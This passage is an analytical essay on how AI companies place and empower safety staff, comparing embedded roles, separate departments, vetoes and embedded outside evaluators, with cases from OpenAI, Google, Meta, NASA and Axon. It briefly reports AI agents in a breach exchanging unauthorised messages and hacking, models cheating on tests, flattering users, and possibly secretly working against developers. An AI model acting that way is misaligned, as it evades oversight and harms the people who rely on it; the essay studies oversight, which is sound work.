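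Small releases are also harder for AI companies. An engineer can divide a new payment system into 50 changes and test each one, but a company can't divide a new model this way because its abilities develop together during training. The advice still works for adjustments after training, such as new instructions or a new reward signal, and for checking a model at several points during a long training run.

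Banks have an advantage over software teams and AI companies because they can measure much of their risk in money. A risk manager can estimate how much a portfolio would lose in a bad month and set a limit in dollars. Traders may dislike the limit, but they can see what it is based on. A safety researcher who finds that a model is slightly more deceptive than the last one has no comparable figure. The interviews with ethics staff showed that managers who work to numerical goals easily overlook concerns without numbers. A bank's shareholders also bear a large part of its losses, whereas the people harmed by an AI failure may have no connection with the company.

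AI companies also have much less experience to learn from. The FCA could study more than 13,000 incidents from one year. OpenAI released only about five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in a similar period. An AI company that adopts a new kind of review will probably wait years before it can tell from its own failure rate whether the review works.

### The timing, closeness and power of checks

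These studies give the most support to checking early and often. In software, frequent small releases with automatic tests were associated with fewer failures in both DORA's surveys and the FCA's records, while a formal approval at the end was associated with slower delivery. The California inspections also fit this pattern, since workplaces didn't have to stop and wait for permission. An AI company could copy the inspections by auditing a random sample of routine changes after release, which wouldn't delay any of the changes. Waiting until after release would be a bad idea for changes the company can't reverse.

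The evidence on closeness is more mixed. DORA favours reviewers from the same team. It argues that separate centres of experts who advise everyone else become bottlenecks, and that the experts lose touch with the work. About a third of low performers used such centres to spread new methods, compared with about a quarter of elite performers, which is not a large difference. *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* reports that recent research in manufacturing suggests safety and production support each other when a company manages them together and can conflict when it manages them separately.

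Yet the inspectors in California were complete outsiders, and the bank study supports having risk managers who are independent of the people they check. The type of fault may explain the difference. A colleague who knows the code is best placed to notice an ordinary mistake in it, but may share the team's deadline and assumptions, which is a bigger problem when the whole team wants to take a risk. NASA gives some technical decisions to engineers who are independent of the project's managers. DORA itself leaves decisions that trade speed against business risk to more senior people.

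None of these researchers varied a reviewer's power while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence on power is indirect. The workplace inspectors had legal powers and reduced injuries. Banks with senior, well-paid risk officers tended to take less risk. The financial firms' change boards could reject changes but rarely did, and the FCA doubted that the boards achieved much. Formal authority to stop a project may therefore have little effect if the people who hold it never expect to use it. To gauge how much power its safety staff have, a company could count the releases they have delayed or changed over their managers' objections, and compare the pay of its head of safety with that of the executive in charge of launches.

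## Embedded staff and separate safety departments in AI companies

Research on other industries doesn't settle how close safety specialists should be to the people whose work they check, and AI companies keep changing their approach. Since 2022, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all moved safety or ethics staff between parts of the company. Google put some of these staff next to its model builders in 2024, then announced in 2026 that it would move about 90 people away from them.

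When an AI company moves its safety specialists, executives usually say the change will bring them closer to the products or to one another, and critics usually say it will weaken them. Both can be right, because a specialist who joins a product team sees more of its work but also reports to a new boss who has a release date to meet.

| | Embedded role | Separate team | Central office plus specialists in product teams |
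|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and promotes them | The product manager | The head of safety | Either, or both together |
| When they see the work | From the first design meeting | When the project shares it, often near release | Specialists early, the office late |
| What they can change | Design, data and code, if they persuade the team | Added safeguards, and the release date if they have the power | Company rules, and the design of some products |
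| How the design usually fails | The specialist keeps quiet or drifts into product work | The team finds out late, or nobody listens | The rules don't fit the products |

### Specialists inside a product team

An embedded specialist's main advantage is that she can raise problems early. If her team is choosing training data, she can suggest leaving out medical records that same afternoon, and the change takes a few hours. Making the same change after training could mean training the model again. She can often make changes herself, for example by writing a test and adding it to the ones that run on every new version.

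A safety or ethics employee embedded in a product team is in the weakest position when she thinks the team shouldn't release its product at all. Her manager has promised the product by a certain date, and he also writes her annual review. Even a fair-minded manager may mark her down without noticing, because he judges people by how much they helped the product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Ali, Christin and colleagues, reports that the technology workers interviewed took this kind of personal risk when they raised a problem.

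Embedded roles also fail in less obvious ways. After a year with the same colleagues, the specialist may come to share their assumptions. When a deadline is close, the manager may ask her to help with ordinary product work, and she will probably agree because everyone else is working late. She also sees only one product. If six teams each notice one strange answer from the same underlying model, each may treat it as a minor fault, whereas someone who saw all six reports would suspect the model.

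### Departments with their own managers

Evaluators on a separate team can report that a model is deceptive without their pay rises depending on the person who trained it. The team can also compare products and employ people whom no single product needs full-time, such as a biologist who tests whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

A separate safety department relies on other teams to tell it what they are building. X's safety staff, for example, had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact about Grok's image tools. By the time the department receives a model, it can usually recommend a filter or a delay, but it is too late to suggest different training data. Its advice is therefore expensive to follow, which gives managers a reason to ignore it even when it is right.

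Executives can also abolish a separate team in a single decision, because it has a name, a head and a budget, though outsiders tend to hear when they do. When an embedded specialist resigns and her manager hires an engineer instead, newspapers don't report the loss. Counting closures in the press would therefore make separate teams look more fragile than embedded roles, even if companies lose both at the same rate.

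Having separate managers doesn't protect safety staff from the company itself. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

### Where warnings get lost

A specialist prevents a failure only if she notices the fault in time, objects to it, and gets the team to act. The share of faults that she stops is the product of three chances, each of which assumes that the step before it went well:

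**share stopped = chance of noticing × chance of objecting × chance that the team acts**

The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumption that embedded staff notice more and influence their colleagues more, while separate staff object more freely.

| Design | Notices | Objects | Team acts | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Separate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
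| Embedded, if objecting were as safe as in a separate team | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Separate, with access as early as an embedded role | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 43% |

The two basic designs perform about equally badly here, but they need different improvements. Embedded staff would benefit most from career protection, because noticing every fault would raise their share only from 32 to 40 per cent. A separate team would benefit most from earlier access, because objecting to every fault it noticed would raise its share only from 27 to 30 per cent.

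These repairs could have side effects. For instance, engineers may tell less to a colleague they can't overrule, which would make her less likely to notice problems. Still, the calculation is a reason to ask where a company's warnings get lost before moving its staff. Putting OpenAI's GPT-4o testers closer to the engineers might not have helped, because the company had heard the testers' concerns and launched anyway.

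### Microsoft's mixed design

A mixed design is meant to combine the advantages of embedded staff and separate departments. A central office writes the rules for the whole company, and specialists in the product teams apply them. Microsoft is the best-known example. Its Office of Responsible AI sets high-level principles and policies for developing and releasing AI.

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, which researched possible harms and advised product teams on how to put the principles into practice, until the company closed it in early 2023 as part of about 10,000 job cuts. Some members moved to product teams and the others lost their jobs, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). A spokesperson said that Microsoft had worked for years to integrate this work with its product and design teams, and that "hundreds" of its employees worked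 on AI ethics.

The closure removed people who had connected the office with the products. Suppose a company has a rule that its products must work fairly for all users. The rule doesn't specify which accents engineers building a speech system should test, how many speakers they should record or how large a difference in errors they should accept. A good specialist on the team can help them decide and tell the office when a rule makes no sense. Without one, the engineers will probably choose whatever fits the schedule, and the office may never find out.

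How well a mixed design works also depends on who promotes the specialists. If the product manager promotes them, the specialists have the same reasons to keep quiet as any other embedded staff, and the central office adds only rules. If the central office promotes them, they can object more safely. Many companies compromise by giving specialists two managers, one for daily work and one for their profession. This means more time in meetings, and the two managers may give conflicting instructions. In its statement about its "hundreds" of employees, Microsoft didn't say who promotes them, though this matters at least as much as their number.

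Embedded staff would have needed some protection in 2023. In a recording leaked to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft executives told the ethics team that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's technology in its products as quickly as possible. Bove reports that calls to slow down for ethical reasons "were not appreciated". The executives evidently thought such calls could delay a release, but Bove gives no figure for any delay the team had caused. A specialist who moved from that team into a product team would have faced the same pressure from her own manager.

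### Whether the work moved into product teams

Meta gave a similar explanation for closing two of its teams. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, and later told Fortune that most of them were still at the company and working directly with product teams. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team. Some members moved to the generative AI product team and others to AI infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. Meta said the change would bring these staff closer to its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

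These statements are evidence that people moved, but not that they kept doing the same work. A fairness researcher who joins a product team may go on studying fairness, or her new manager may ask her to make the model faster. If 24 specialists moved and each then spent half the week on ordinary product work, the company would have lost the equivalent of 12 specialists but could still truthfully say it had all 24. The move to infrastructure is especially hard to interpret, because people who work on computing systems usually have little to do with how a product treats its users.

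Meta may have lost little by breaking up its Responsible AI team. ITPro cites reports that the team had "little autonomy" and had to get through a lot of bureaucracy. Some of its members may have had more influence in their new jobs.

Later evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging. In 2024 Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff often still lacked authority over products, and in 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate most of its risk reviews. The plan to replace human review with a questionnaire suggests that capable ethics specialists were not yet on most product teams, although specialists could have helped to fill it in.

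To find out whether a team's work moved, someone would have to list the team's duties before the closure and check a year later who was doing each one, and for how many hours. Microsoft and Meta reported only where the employees were.

### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has changed its safety organisation more often than most companies. In May 2024 it disbanded Superalignment, the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that week, and John Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Superalignment had trouble getting chips. This is a common weakness of separate teams, because other people can control their resources even when they have their own leaders and research programme.

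That August, when Fortune reported on AGI safety researchers leaving OpenAI, the company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". OpenAI later closed another team, which worked on AGI readiness, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

In February 2026 news came out that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, as described in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. TechCrunch, as quoted by the website Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to OpenAI's own staff. A separate team did technical research on alignment, and OpenAI was advertising jobs on it, according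 to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The closure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's technical safety work. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became the company's "chief futurist" and announced five months later that he was leaving.

### Safety teams under a head of research

OpenAI made a much larger change in July 2026. It put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that Zeff quotes in Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

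According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. The safety teams still have their own managers, so they aren't embedded in the usual sense, but they are no longer wholly outside the research organisation whose models they examine. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this is the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed safety under a research leader.

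Chen told Wired that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". This is the usual argument for embedding safety staff, and it is a good one, because evaluators who know what researchers plan to train next month can have the right tests ready.

The drawback appears when safety staff and researchers disagree. In a company with a fully separate safety department, the chief executive may settle such disputes. At OpenAI, it could now be Glaese, who is responsible for both sides. She can settle a dispute quickly because she understands both jobs, but she may do so without anyone above her hearing about it, and her own boss runs research.

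Since adopting the new structure, OpenAI has paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This is good evidence that safety staff who report to a research leader can still get models held back. It is less clear whether they could in a normal year, because OpenAI was recovering from the Hugging Face breach and much of the industry was watching.

The reorganisation is not a good explanation for the breach either. Wired reported the change on July 10, nine days before OpenAI discovered what its models were doing, but an internal team had seen early signs in May, so whatever went wrong with those warnings began under the old structure.

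### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On August 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report within a day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

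Neither side disputes that OpenAI had divided responsibility by subject among senior staff, and nobody seems to have lost a job over it. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its own story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a team. If several people do related work for the same boss but no longer have a manager whose only job is to coordinate them, people could reasonably disagree about whether the team still exists.

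CTech reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Dividing the work by subject should help with that, because a cyber specialist who works closely with OpenAI's security engineers will probably learn more about real attacks than one who works mainly with biologists.

This arrangement is risky because some dangers belong to more than one subject. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that had learned to exchange unauthorised messages were also capable hackers. A person responsible only for hacking ability might have considered the messages someone else's responsibility, and the person responsible for the messages might not have known how well the agents could hack. Constantin writes that no single team now has a complete view. Jain can still form one if all the subject leaders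 report to her, but she also has to run the rest of safety systems.

OpenAI continued to assess catastrophic risks, since its finding about Astra's cyber abilities came about a week after the supposed closure. But that finding came from tests within one subject, so it can't show how well the new arrangement handles a danger that spans several subjects.

### The people who left

OpenAI lost several senior people during these changes. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, quit in the autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should be run like nuclear plants. Robinson knew the company from the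 inside, but in his article he makes a case for stronger safeguards and does not measure the effects of the reorganisation.

It is hard to tell whether people left because of the reorganisations or OpenAI reorganised because they were leaving. Heidecke's departure and the merger, for example, became public at the same time. Either way, the departures may matter more than the reporting lines. A new head of safety systems has to rebuild the relationships that staff without formal power rely on, and OpenAI has had three people in that job since 2024, counting Lilian Weng, who left that year.

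### Google's two moves

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai said in *Building for our AI future* that these changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what.

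Google was therefore building a mixed design, with some specialists near the model builders and others in a central department. It had just paused Gemini's image generator after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Pichai didn't mention the episode in the memo, but involving specialists earlier is a sensible response to a fault that testers could have found before release.

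In August 2026 Google announced a move in the other direction, with a team of about 90 people leaving DeepMind for global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. It isn't clear how many of the 90 had come to DeepMind in the 2024 move.

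Some members objected, fearing that they would have less access to the work of Gemini's developers and so wouldn't know which questions to ask, and that their research would become less independent. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* gives this account, citing the Wall Street Journal. Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer, saying that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

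Separating a safety team from the developers is the usual way to make it more independent, and Google did this with the 90 staff. The complaint about independence still makes sense because the staff now depend on global affairs instead of DeepMind. A manager at DeepMind might want a test to go well because he wants to release the model, while a manager in global affairs might want it to go well because he has to tell governments that Google's models are safe. If a test showed that Gemini could help someone make a chemical weapon, publishing the result would make the global affairs manager's job harder.

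Google's choice has some advantages. Staff in global affairs may have better access to senior executives, and people who talk to regulators every week are likely to know which risks could soon become legal problems. Ethics staff have tended to win arguments when they could point to a regulator. But these advantages are for policy work. Early access matters most for testing a new model, and Google didn't address the staff's worry about it in its answer.

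The move could combine the weaknesses of both designs if the team now sees models late and answers to someone with a stake in its results. Google could prevent much of this by guaranteeing the team access to every major version of Gemini and letting it report directly to whoever approves releases.

### No measured change in speed or quality

None of the announcements or news reports about these reorganisations includes measurements of speed or quality from before and after the change. In his memo, Pichai said he wanted to improve "velocity and execution", and credited an earlier merger of Google's two main AI laboratories with helping to accelerate Gemini. He gave no figures for the acceleration, and the merger joined two groups of researchers, so it provides little evidence about where to put safety staff.

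The Hugging Face breach is a much better explanation than OpenAI's merger of safety and research for most of the delays that followed the merger, so a simple comparison of dates would be misleading. It is also unknown how much the new reporting lines contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate, if at all, because OpenAI had also changed its security and monitoring by then.

Existing trends are another problem. Chen wrote that OpenAI's releases were already coming faster before the merger, and gave this as a reason for merging. Suppose the gap between releases had fallen from 12 weeks to 10 and then to 8, and was 6 after a reorganisation. The company could report that the gap had shrunk by a quarter, although the reorganisation had changed nothing.

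Google's results will be just as hard to interpret. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive earlier in August (Nolan, 2026), and the responsibility team's move was part of a broader effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google. If the next Gemini model is late or unsafe, any of these changes could be the cause.

Companies could learn more from a narrower measure, such as how many days before release a specialist first gets to use a model. OpenAI promised its safety staff an earlier role, so that number should have gone up there since July. The staff at Google fear that the number will go down at their company. Both companies could check this from their own records within a few months, without waiting for a failure.

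Google also missed a chance to run a small experiment. Some of the 90 asked to stay in DeepMind. Google could have picked half of them at random to stay, then compared how early each group saw new models and how often developers changed something because of that group's findings.

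## Advisory boards, the power to stop a release, and outside assessors

The place of safety specialists in a company affects what they notice and how freely they object. Their formal power determines what happens after they object. That power comes in roughly four degrees:

| Power | What the project must do | Time it can cost | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that managers may ignore | Nothing | Hours of meetings | Faults that managers already want to fix |
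| Advice that managers must answer | Reply, with reasons | Days of writing, usually without delaying the release | Faults that a manager would be embarrassed to dismiss in writing |
| Required signature | Get approval, or appeal to someone more senior | The wait for a review, any fixes and the appeal | Faults that a project's managers would accept but their bosses wouldn't |
| Veto | Stop until the specialist agrees | No upper limit | Faults that even the chief executive would accept |

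American transport law requires a response to some safety advice. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. Replying takes some staff time but doesn't stop any trains, and people can check the reply after the next accident. A similar rule might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when its testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update. Someone would have spent an hour explaining the reasons for overriding their concerns, and might have thought of testing for sycophancy.

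More power increases both the benefit of a good reviewer and the harm from a bad one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 releases have a serious fault. A reviewer objects to 16 of those and to 8 of the 80 sound releases. Acting on an objection delays a release by three weeks and fixes any fault. If managers can overrule the reviewer, they wrongly reject 2 of the 16 correct objections and rightly reject 6 of the 8 false alarms.

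| Who has the last word | Net weeks saved if a repair after release takes 15 weeks | Net weeks saved if it takes 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, who ignore every objection | 0 | 0 |
| Managers, who consider each objection | 162 | 8 |
| The reviewer, who has a veto | 168 | −8 |

When repairs are slow, the veto does slightly better than letting managers decide, even though the managers recognise three-quarters of the false alarms. This is because one missed fault takes up as much time as four unnecessary delays. The managers do better when repairs are quick, and would also do better when repairs are slow if they wrongly rejected only one correct objection instead of two. So a veto makes most sense when faults are hard to reverse and managers have a strong reason to reject good objections.

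### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 but remained free to ignore its advice. The arrangement worked well at first. In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras.

The board later spent about a year discussing a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers, and in spring 2022 voted eight to four against it. On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan to put Taser drones in schools, without waiting for the board to review it. Members criticised the plan in public. On June 5 Smith said Axon was pausing the project, and the next day nine members, a majority of the board, announced their resignations.

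The board's vote delayed Axon very little and did not stop the announcement. Smith paused the plan three days into a public outcry, so it is hard to tell how much the board's objections contributed. He did not renounce the plan, which left Axon free to return to it. The resignations drew more attention than the vote had, but each member could resign only once. Axon later set up a new advisory council, which started without most of the people who knew about the company's earlier disputes.

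### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both leave release decisions to executives. These are the rules with which the two companies began 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff | The teams that test models and safeguards, with comments from other experts |
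| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he chooses | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | The board |

Both companies have since revised their rules or started to, and Anthropic's policy now relies more on regular risk reports.

OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Executives who agree with a recommendation can still stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a chief executive who disagrees can go ahead unless the board intervenes.

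At Anthropic, the officer's approval is closer to a requirement, so the officer's independence matters a great deal. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He understands the models well and is senior enough for people to listen to him, but he also shares responsibility for the research that a refusal would delay.

The Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power at OpenAI. It can halt a release even if the framework would allow it, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. But the committee is part-time and can stop a release only for faults that other people report to it. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much it achieves because, like the financial firms' change boards, it may prevent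 faults without rejecting anything.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During its launch 16 days earlier, a piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

The investigators found that the shuttle programme's managers controlled technical standards as well as schedule and budget, so the people who could waive a safety requirement were under pressure to launch on time. They urged NASA to create a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would control the technical requirements, be the only body that could waive them, and check independently that each shuttle was ready to fly.

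NASA set up such an authority over the next two years, then loosened the design in 2006. Its technical authorities now cover engineering, safety and health, and they work alongside projects but report through a separate chain of command. If one of them disagrees with a project manager, either side can take the dispute to their superiors and ultimately to the head of NASA. Meanwhile, the manager may go ahead at their own risk if they tell the next level up. The authorities' signature is required, but a refusal can be appealed, so the arrangement is weaker than the one the investigators proposed.

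In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but did not appeal, because they thought the danger was to the shuttle rather than the crew. Discovery flew on July 4 and returned safely.

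One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, since a launch with a 5 per cent chance of disaster will usually succeed. But unlike with Columbia, the most senior person at NASA heard the objection, answered it, and publicly accepted responsibility for the decision.

The long-term record is also hard to interpret. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions and none in the 22 that followed. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of 22 flights without a loss. NASA also changed the foam and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so if flights did become safer, the improvement can't be attributed to the technical authority alone.

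The case for spending time on such reviews is stronger. After the Columbia accident, NASA did not launch another shuttle for 129 weeks. If a review had delayed every launch by a week, it would have taken 129 launches to lose as much time, and NASA flew only 135 shuttle missions in total. This assumes the review would have prevented the accident, but even a review with only a fair chance of doing so would have been worth a few days per flight.

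### Outside assessors with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators have no power to stop a release. Their influence depends on what the companies let them see and publish.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued for placing outside evaluators within AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the problems that led to the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development. It also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents or how its staff respond to alarms. OpenAI had gone somewhat further. It has supported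 independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, but those testers still saw only the model and not how the company operated.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

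Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful but generous, because bank examiners represent a regulator and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support might make their role more like that of bank examiners.

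A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including problems that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
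- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it looks like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. He still welcomes the help, which could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful for telling the public whether they are safe.

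Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many records of past training runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It covers computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. The unredacted report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

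| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but the team needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof to use what employees say | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
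| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public material |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether they affected its findings | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined |

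Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

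This is a serious limit. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, much of what went wrong showed up in messages between people, such as an alert that on-call staff dismissed. An assessor with access only to the models could easily miss that. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. It has sensible reasons to start small, since Slack messages also contain trade secrets and personal matters. But it could at least let assessors search the channels where staff discuss incidents.

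### What the assessors can tell the public

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic are the best evidence so far on how the arrangement works. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could therefore publicly disagree with Anthropic on an important point.

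METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions on risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a good reason, especially for a company worried about a race, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

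Auditors normally check a company against an agreed standard, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks outside groups can play a valuable part but worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready. More access would not fix this by itself, but it would give researchers more evidence to develop these methods.

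Embedded assessors should delay releases very little, because the company doesn't need their approval and they can work while training continues. The company still has to prepare secure computers, answer questions and check draft reports for trade secrets. If six assessors each took up two hours of OpenAI staff time a week for four months, that would total about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. The two-hour figure is invented, but even ten times as much would be small for a company with thousands of employees. The assessors could cause a longer delay only by finding something that persuades executives to stop.

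### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

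The researchers believe OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

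The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not publishing details, but this makes its account hard to check.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could lead other staff to tell assessors less than the rules allow, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the individuals by publishing examples of what staff may tell METR. The rules it announced in November give employees a clearer procedure, but also give the company more control over what assessors can use. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI, or independent proof, before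 it can publish something an employee told it.

### Robinson's case for the care of a nuclear plant

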